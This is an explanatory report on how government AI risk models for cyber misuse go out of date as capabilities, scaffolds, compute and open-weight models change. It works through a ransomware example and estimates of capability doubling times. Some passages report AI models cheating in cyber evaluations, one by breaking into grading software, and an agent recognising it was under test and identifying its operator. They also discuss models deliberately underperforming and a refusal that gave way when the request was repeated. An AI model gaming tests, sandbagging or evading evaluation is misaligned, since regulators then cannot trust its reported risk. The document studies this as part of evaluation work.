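# How fast official AI risk models must be revised as capabilities change

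## What is an official AI risk model, and which parts of it can go out of date?

An official AI risk model is a calculation, maintained by a regulator, that turns the results of tests on AI systems into an estimate of harm, such as an expected loss in dollars per year. The regulator, rather than the firms the model applies to, chooses the form of the calculation and its numbers. Banking already has official risk models, while those for AI are still mostly proposals. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs its own models to project what each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital the bank must hold.

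An official AI risk model can go out of date because the AI it covers keeps changing. Developers release new AI models, find new ways of making them reason and build new software around them, so a test result may not mean what it did last year. Someone then has to revise the risk model, and if it has legal force, the revision has to go through a legal procedure. How urgent and difficult the revision is depends on which part of the risk model is wrong.

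### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability and severity of a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Officials need both because estimates alone leave unknown gaps, and they can't weigh one precaution against another using only scenarios.

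A capability score, such as the share of tasks that an AI system solved on a hacking test, does not measure harm. It also does not show how many criminals would use the system, whom they would attack, how well the victims defend themselves or what a successful attack would cost. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat the score as an input to a risk model, never as its output.

The distinction matters in practice because most AI companies' safety frameworks use only the score. A result above some threshold triggers a set of precautions, but nobody has measured the risk, so nobody can say how much of it the precautions remove. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To set a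 similar limit on outcomes for AI, a regulator needs a way to connect scores to outcomes.

### A prototype for cyberattacks

One of the few worked examples comes from SaferAI, a research organisation whose staff led both of those papers. The methodology paper sets out six steps, and its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies them to criminals and states that use AI to attack computer systems.

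The researchers first chose scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities in their illustration, and kept nine, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state's hackers stealing weapons designs. They then broke each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They split the chance of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any required stage fails.

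The third step estimates the risk in a world without useful AI. In the scenario that the cyber paper documents in full, gangs of about ten people break into small firms through a flaw in a web application, steal data, encrypt what is left and demand a ransom. An attack has to get through nine uncertain stages. Each has at least an even chance of success, and multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, the total is roughly $102 million a year.

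The figure of ten gangs shows how uncertain such inputs can be. Murray and colleagues began with a rough count of 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They then assumed that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, 80 of those target firms of this size, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and about ten of those get in through a software flaw. They put the plausible range at one to 40 gangs.

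In the fourth step, the researchers chose tests to represent AI capability. They wanted tests on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum, since a test that every system passes can't be used to distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones. They chose Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had rewarded people for finding.

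The fifth step connects a score to a factor through two conversions. The first turns the score into a level of ability, which the researchers define as the hardest task that the system can reliably do. This is awkward on BountyBench, where the best system in their October 2025 figures had detected five of 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks, starting from the easiest task, that added up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to do the first 14 tasks and nothing harder, although it had done only two of them. Murray and colleagues admit that the procedure is imperfect.

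The second conversion turns the level of ability into a value for the factor. No data exist for this step, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. They asked each expert what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could do a given task but nothing harder. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed one another's reasons and estimated again. One scenario required 50 such judgements per expert in each round, and the process took weeks or months. The researchers approached 43 specialists, but only nine took part, and they covered one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five invented cybersecurity experts. Replacing human experts with a model might speed up revision, but where both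 groups estimated the same scenario, the humans expected a far larger rise in total risk, at the extreme more than ten times as large.

The last step combines the estimates into a range of possible losses. The researchers fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1, to each estimated probability. For counts and dollar amounts, they used a stretched version of the same curve, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew one value for every factor, multiplied them and repeated this many thousands of times. Each run used values from a single expert, so that one person's pessimism or optimism affected every factor. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, with October 2025 AI and estimates from the simulated experts, the middle 90% of results ranged from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year.

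AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Part of that fall looks like an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that had raised the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The prototype is good evidence that people can build this kind of model, but weak evidence about the size of the risk.

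### Four parts that age differently

In a smaller model with invented numbers, 20 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks per year, and each successful attack costs its victim $500,000. The chance of success depends on how well the AI system the criminals use scores on a hacking test.

| Test score (invented) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $10 million |
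| 40% | 4% | $20 million |
| 60% | 8% | $40 million |
| 100% | 15% | $75 million |

For an AI system that scores 40%, the calculation is 20 × 50 × 0.04 × $500,000, or $20 million. The model's structure is its pathways, variables and equations, which includes the decision to multiply these four factors and to make only one of them depend on the score. Each number inside the structure is a parameter. The score mapping is the rule in the first two columns that converts a score into the value of a parameter. The test is not part of the calculation, but it provides the score that the calculation uses.

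The test goes out of date once AI systems solve all of it. The calculation then returns $75 million for every new system, no matter how much stronger it is than the last. The regulator needs a harder test and a new score mapping, because the old table has no row for the new scores. In the prototype, that would mean consulting the experts again.

The score mapping can go out of date while the test still works. Suppose criminals obtain better software for running AI as an agent, and a system with the same 40% score now lets them succeed 6% of the time. The true harm is then $30 million, but the calculation still gives $20 million. Changes in agent software and reasoning methods both have this effect, and the error can't be detected from the score alone.

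Other parameters change for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. If the number of criminal groups rises from 20 to 30, the true harm is again $30 million, while the model still gives $20 million. Correcting the estimate requires a new count of the groups, which takes police and industry data but no AI specialists. Real parameters of this kind can change sharply. Surveys by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues relied on, put the average ransom payment at $2 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025.

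The structure goes out of date when the equations no longer match how attacks work. The prototype's ransomware scenario requires gangs to both steal and encrypt data, but Cl0p, a well-known gang that used to do both, now increasingly just steals it. A regulator could work around this by setting the encryption stage's chance of success to 100%, but the damage figure would still be for attacks that include encryption. Better safeguards could also require a change in structure. The prototype has no factor for the chance that criminals get past a developer's protections, because the researchers judged that determined attackers mostly could. If protections improved until only half of attackers got through, the toy model would need a fifth factor, and its $20 million estimate would fall to $10 million.

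Regulators will also be most reluctant to make structural repairs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that structural choices are difficult to revisit. A new variable needs its own evidence, and it can change what the existing parameters mean.

Comparing the calculation with actual losses would help catch these errors, but only partly. As Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper, AI capability and criminal behaviour change at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one caused a jump in losses. In the toy model, a regulator that observed $30 million of harm would know that something was wrong, but not whether to consult AI evaluators or the police about it.

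### What changes when a regulator owns the model

A developer that owns its risk model can update a number the same day a new result comes in, and it knows its AI system better than any outsider. But it also has a commercial interest in a low risk estimate. Two developers may also represent the same scenario differently, and Jackson and colleagues point out that comparing the outputs is then a separate problem.

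If the regulator owns the risk model, that problem goes away because the same structure and parameters apply to everybody. But revisions are slower, because a change to an official model can alter every firm's obligations at once, and firms will expect notice, reasons and a chance to object. The regulator also needs evaluation results, which will most likely come from the developers.

Touzet and colleagues propose a different division of labour. Regulators would require developers to model their own risks, and independent experts would audit the work. Regulators would then compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance when deciding whether to certify a system for deployment. Touzet and colleagues offer this as one coherent option and leave policymakers to choose the institutions and decide how much risk to tolerate.

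Under that proposal, the regulator sets the limit and developers do the calculation, so there is no official risk model in the strict sense. Developers would do most of the work of keeping up with AI. But the regulator probably couldn't stay out of the calculation for long. If the limit is $25 million a year and an AI system scores 60% on the invented test, a developer that counts 20 criminal groups gets $40 million and fails, while one that counts ten gets $20 million and passes. To hold both to the same standard, the regulator would have to set the number of groups, and would then be responsible for a parameter that goes out of date.

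No government appears to run an official model of catastrophic AI risk, although the evidence is indirect because an agency could have an unpublished one. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals, the SaferAI method and a network model for setting risk thresholds, and both come from researchers. Under the legal frameworks they review, developers must assess the risk and are largely free to choose the method. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. California's SB 53 describes the outcome to avoid, an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but has developers assess the risk of it. Britain's National Risk Register comes closer to an official model, since the government itself rates threats from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact, but it does not convert the test scores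 of AI systems into expected harm.

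## How do new models, reasoning methods and agent scaffolds change what a test score means?

The invented model above treats a test score as a fixed fact about an AI system. In that model, a score of 40% means a 4% chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and therefore $20 million of harm a year. Real scores depend on how the testers ran the test, and the harm that corresponds to a given score depends on who can use the system and how well the victims defend themselves. Six kinds of change can make the calculation inaccurate, and they don't all affect the same part of it.

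### Saturation

A test saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so a better system can't score noticeably higher. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has seen this happen to its own hacking tasks. In late 2023, AI models completed 9% of the apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they completed 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years of experience.

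A few months later, models were solving the hardest tasks too. AISI summarises its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Because the models almost never failed on long tasks, the data can't show how long a task must be before they start to fail, and the upper ends of the time horizon estimates are very uncertain.

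To keep the suite usable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) and runs them in simple agent software. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The restrictions keep old and new models comparable, but the score then describes performance under limits that criminals have no reason to follow.

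METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems mainly on software tasks, has the same difficulty. Since May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Near the upper limit of what the tests can measure, results depend more on the analyst's choices. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

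Saturation makes the top of an official risk model's score mapping unreliable. This starts before any system reaches 100%, because the highest rows depend on a handful of tasks. The resulting error can only understate the strongest systems.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation that an AI model uses while answering, rather than during training. More of it lets an agent reason for longer, run more commands and recover from more mistakes. Testers cap it to control costs, and the cap affects the score.

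In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much scores rise with a larger token budget. They gave five tests to six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All the models used the same agent software, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was right. The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded, which let them work out the score at any smaller budget. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above each test's usual level, or above the top of the usual range where testers differ.

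| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

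The two software tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but multiplying it by several hundred still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

Scores also depend on how a model uses its tokens. Letting it submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails.

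Models do much better on hacking tests when given larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14 hours. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at that limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which a criminal could afford.

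If a system scores 40% on the toy model's test with a small budget and 60% with a large one, the calculation gives either $20 million or $40 million. Both scores are correct, so the regulator has to say which budget the score mapping assumes.

Stating the token budget only partly solves the problem, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Two systems with the same score at 2.5 million tokens may score very differently at 50 million. A mapping based on the older system would then understate the newer one, even if the testers followed identical rules. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The regulator therefore needs scores at several budgets and an estimate of how many tokens attackers would use.

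A larger token budget does not always improve an agent's results by much. When METR (2026) raised the budget of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on METR's tasks barely changed. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports continued improvement from 100,000 to 100 million tokens across four benchmarks, but with shrinking gains at the largest budgets. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding, hacking and mathematics. If so, the budget is essential information in a cyber risk model but may matter less in a risk model for laboratory biology, where feedback is slow.

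### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold is the software around an AI model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps as an agent. Testers write scaffolds as part of elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. But anyone can write a better scaffold later, so a model can become more capable after its official test. Kasirzadeh (2024) warns in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that such improvements after release complicate companies' risk assessments.

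*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench in two scaffolds. The model scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in a general-purpose one called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to five. The gap under the original time limit therefore mostly reflected Codex's speed rather than greater ability.

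That is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because an attacker who can wait for days may get the same result from either scaffold. In that case, the official score was too low from the start.

METR found no clear advantage for the companies' own products. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds. It then resampled the data many times to see how easily chance could reverse the order. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks leave the agent to work alone.

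In some tests, the scaffold has a large effect on the score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's score by as much as 28 points on the harder questions of GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on those questions. Digital Matters' blog post *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an even wider gap on a reasoning test, where the model scored 62.7% in a neutral scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own.

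Some of these differences are noise. In a small comparison described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's result on 15 customer-service tasks varied by up to four tasks between scaffolds, but random variation alone could shift it by about two. Other differences come from faulty connections between the scaffold and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In its own experiments, the paper compares switching scaffolds with rerunning the same one. It finds that switching has a real effect for some pairings of model and scaffold, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model.

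A regulator therefore can't correct for scaffolds by adding the same number of points to every score. The size of the effect depends on the test too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of models are under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The result ranges from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

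The regulator has to retest to find out which part of the risk model has failed. If the new scaffold raises a system's score from 40% to 60%, the old score was out of date, but the existing mapping from scores to risk may still be right. If the scaffold helps with real attacks but the score stays at 40%, as in the earlier example, the mapping is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models should assess the whole AI system, including its tools, scaffold and interfaces. This is sensible, but it greatly increases the number of things to test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, while a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. An official score will therefore nearly always be for a slightly old scaffold. It may also be for an old version of the AI model. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview,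 under the same name, completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before.

### Contamination, cheating and recognition of tests

Contamination can also raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested. It occurs when a test's answers leak into the material that a model learns from or sees during the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a case in which an official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service test, loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test's own questions.

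Cheating has a similar effect. In July 2026, AISI reported that AI models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses automated searches to find cheating, then several people review the suspicious attempts and decide the final scores. It isn't obvious how much to deduct in a hacking test, because an agent that gets the answer by breaking into the grading software hasn't solved the set problem but has shown some hacking skill.

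Agents may also work out that somebody is testing them. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in a sealed environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The experiment didn't show that the agent performed differently as a result, but a system that deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks would get a score that understated its risk.

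Faults in the test itself are easier to measure. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were reviewed by people and AI models and checked for exploits before release, yet within months there were more than 50 open defect reports from users. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with records of past attempts, used AI agents to look for faults, and left the final decisions to the human maintainers. They found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Twelve tasks had deteriorated since release because they relied on software packages or websites that changed.

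The researchers then ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired test. Scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents' ranks by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same. On five tasks, the share of successful attempts rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mostly because the old grading software had rejected valid solutions. Some other tasks became stricter, and the two weakest agents lost points.

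A 12-point error would matter in the toy model. If repairs to the test raise a system's score from 40% to 52%, and the regulator interpolates linearly between the table's rows, the estimated chance of success rises from 4% to 6.4% and the estimated harm from $20 million to $32 million a year, even though criminals can do no more than before. The error is in the score rather than the equations. The remedy is to repair the test, run it again, and check whether the experts who set the mapping based their judgements on the faulty tasks.

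### Falling costs and open weights

Even a perfectly accurate test score doesn't measure how many people can use the system. Developers of closed models run them on their own computers and can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and run it privately. The developer then permanently loses those controls, and users can often reverse training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

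AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for general ability, placing GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

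Open-weight models have cut the price of an attempted attack by more than they have caught up in ability. An attempt of 100 million tokens at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. For $850, an attacker could make ten attempts with Claude or about 700 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek attempts would be weaker, because V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind an older and weaker Claude model in the network attack. When V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times.

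In the toy model, wider access raises the number of criminal groups or the number of attempts each group can make. Both are parameters, so the regulator can update them without changing the score mapping or the test.

Open weights can also affect the structure of the risk model. The chance that criminals get past a developer's safeguards would be close to 100% for an open AI model and perhaps much lower for a closed one. The risk model would need a separate branch for each, and an estimate of how many criminals switch between open and closed models.

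The SaferAI prototype measures AI's effect against a baseline with no useful AI. Once a capable model is free to download, that comparison no longer shows how much harm a new closed model would add, because criminals could use the free one instead.

### Attackers and defenders adapt

Criminals and their targets also learn to use AI, so the same score can later mean more damage or less. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. If defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers who relied on it can no longer use it. Suppose a system scores 40%, and such repairs cut its chance of success from 4% to 2%. Expected harm in the toy model then falls from $20 million to $10 million, even though the system and its score haven't changed.

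Extra computation may favour attackers, however. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that the SaferAI researchers used, with BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates a security incident. Success on Cybench rose as agents spent more money and used more tokens. On BOTS, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best score at lower cost, and more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better. Agents with money left often kept searching after they had missed the decisive clue. These are only two tests, and extra computation may help defenders more when they look for flaws before an attack than when they investigate afterwards.

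Current tests do little to show how well real defences would hold. AISI's simulated networks contain no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A high score therefore shows that a system can break into an undefended network. The experts who set the mapping have to guess how it would fare against real defences, and their guesses go out of date when companies improve their security.

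Adaptation also threatens a risk model's structure more than any other change. According to Jackson and colleagues, existing methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and don't allow for AI systems that attack autonomously. The toy model makes the same assumption, because it multiplies the number of groups by the attempts each can make, as if people's working time set the limit. If agents carry out whole attacks, the limit may be the money available for computation or the supply of vulnerable targets. Changing the value of "attempts per group" could hide the problem for a year or two, but modellers still wouldn't know why the number had changed or when it would change again.

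### Do open-ended tests last longer?

Regulators could avoid some of this by choosing better tests, but less than they would hope. AI systems soon get full marks on puzzles, because each has a single answer. A long simulation, a real piece of work or an experiment with human participants leaves more room for scores to rise and resembles the harm more closely.

AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks mentioned above, are among the most realistic hacking tests in use. One of them, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours. When AISI published its first results from two ranges in March 2026, no model had completed either. By May, the later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The ranges began to lose their usefulness as tests of whether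 a system can finish at about the same time as the narrow tasks became less useful.

The ranges remained useful in another way, because AISI counts how many steps each system completes. That count showed that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI is also making the ranges harder by adding active defences.

Scores on tests based on real work have risen quickly too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that somebody once paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index doesn't measure catastrophic risk, and a system could do well on it without being useful to a criminal. But the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, even though the test is open-ended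 and based on human standards.

Tests of judgement remain harder for models to pass. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Scores on such tests can still rise a lot, but a pass mark cannot distinguish between systems that all fail or all pass, so a regulator would need finer grades, which people would have to award.

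Human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task, seem most likely to last. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

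A scale of hours saved has no fixed maximum, and it is close to what a risk model needs. An uplift study of hacking could measure the change in attackers' success directly, so experts would have less need to guess it from a puzzle score. But the METR figure applies to one research task and compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. New models and scaffolds will make the figure obsolete even if the method stays sound, and each update will need new participants. Uplift studies also assume that a person is doing the attack, and the person's speed may no longer matter if an agent can do it alone.

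### New values or a new structure?

Most of the changes can be repaired with new values in some circumstances and require a new structure in others.

| Change | New values are enough when | A new structure is needed when |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A harder test measures the same skill, and experts set a new score mapping | The new test measures whole attacks, while the model multiplies separate stages |
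| Inference compute | Attackers spend about as much as the testers did | Spending differs widely, or newer systems gain more from it |
| Scaffolds | A retest captures the added ability | The scaffold takes over work that the model assigns to people |
| Contamination and faulty tests | The regulator can repair the test and run it again | AI systems may be hiding their ability |
| Cheaper and open models | More people carry out the same kind of attack | Safeguards restrain users of some systems but not others |
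| Adaptation | Defences or typical losses change within known types of attack | Attacks follow new steps, or agents act without a human group |

Saturation, scaffolds and faulty tests mainly require more testing and new expert judgements. That can be slow and expensive, but the equations can usually stay the same. Inference compute and adaptation are more likely to require new equations, because they introduce factors that the toy model leaves out, such as an attacker's budget or an agent that works alone.

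The regulator can make later revisions easier by replacing the fixed 50 attempts per group with a yearly computing budget divided by the cost of an attempt. After a price cut, only the cost per attempt would need updating. At $85 an attempt, a budget of $4,250 pays for the original 50. If the price falls to $46, the same budget pays for 92, and expected harm for a system that scores 40% rises from $20 million to about $37 million.

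The new equation can also introduce new errors. At $1.19 an attempt, it allows each group more than 3,500 attacks a year and puts the total harm at $1.4 billion, even if the cheaper system is only as capable as the old one. The groups would probably run short of suitable victims or of people to negotiate the ransoms long before they reached that many attacks. The regulator would have to add those limits to the equation and find evidence for each.

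## How quickly would an official model have to be revised?

These changes make an official risk model less accurate as its evidence ages, and the evidence is already old on the day a new version takes effect. The revision lag, L, is the time from the evidence cut-off for a revision to the day the revision takes effect. The review interval, T, is the time from that day until the next version takes effect. If a regulator stops gathering evidence in January, puts the new version into force in July and replaces it the following July, L is 6 months, T is 12 months, and the evidence is 18 months old by the time the version is replaced.

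### From age to error

A simple formula converts that age into an error, assuming that AI capability doubles every D months and that a risk parameter grows as capability to the power e. The parameter doubles whenever capability doubles if e is 1, and whenever capability quadruples if e is 0.5. Over L + T months, capability doubles (L + T)/D times while the official value stays the same, so the value is too low by a factor of up to 2^(e(L + T)/D) just before the regulator replaces it.

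With D at four months, the formula gives these errors on a version's last day:

| Revision lag (months) | Review interval (months) | Too low by, if e = 1 | Too low by, if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 12 | 9.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 6 | 3 | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3 | 2 times | 1.4 times |

The middle rows show that shortening the procedure and revising more often have separate benefits. Cutting a month from either the lag or the interval between revisions reduces the error on a version's last day by the same amount, but cutting the lag also reduces the error on every earlier day. With a six-month lag and e = 1, a new version's estimate is already 2.8 times too low when it takes effect, however often the model is revised.

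By the same formula, L + T must be no more than D/e to keep the error within a factor of two. That limit is four months if e is 1 and eight months if e is 0.5. An annual review would be too slow unless e were very small. Even with no lag, it would allow an eightfold error at e = 1. The lag can't be zero, because testing AI systems and consulting experts take weeks. One month is probably close to the technical minimum, not counting any legal procedure.

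These are upper limits, because a working score mapping does some of the regulator's updating automatically. A stronger AI system scores higher, so the same table gives it a higher chance of success. But this updating fails once the test saturates, or when a new scaffold helps with real attacks without changing the score. Strictly, e should describe only the growth in risk that the score doesn't reflect.

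### How fast does capability double?

The best-known measurements use time horizons. In version 1.1 of its estimates, METR (2026) found that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The table converts these figures to months and applies the formula to the slowest and fastest procedures above.

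| Measurement | Doubling time in months (range) | L + T = 18, e = 1 | L + T = 18, e = 0.5 | L + T = 4, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks since 2019 | 6.4 (5.3–7.3) | 6.9 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Software tasks since 2023 | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) | 18 times | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Software tasks since 2024 | 2.9 | 73 times | 8.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Hacking tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 (4.1–5.0) | 14 times | 3.8 times | 1.8 times |

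METR's ranges reflect statistical uncertainty, whereas AISI's shows only how far the estimate moves when the analysts leave out any one model. For the post-2023 software trend, METR's range puts the 18-month error at e = 1 between 11 and 35 times. For a regulator with a four-month cycle, the same range gives an error of only 1.7 to 2.2 times. A fast procedure therefore also makes the regulator less dependent on knowing D.

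Other analysts get similar results from METR's data. AISI's own fit, for 80% reliability, gives 4.2 months since late 2024. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates about 4.3 months (range 3.7 to 5.1), but warns that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. Those curves may still imply very different errors 18 months from now.

Four months is a reasonable working figure for the recent past, but it may already be too long. AISI's estimate was still eight months in November 2025 and fell to 4.7 months within three months. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

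Some evidence supports the second possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A model with twice the score isn't twice as capable, so the index has no natural doubling time, but it can show a change of pace. Anthropic's rate of progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025.

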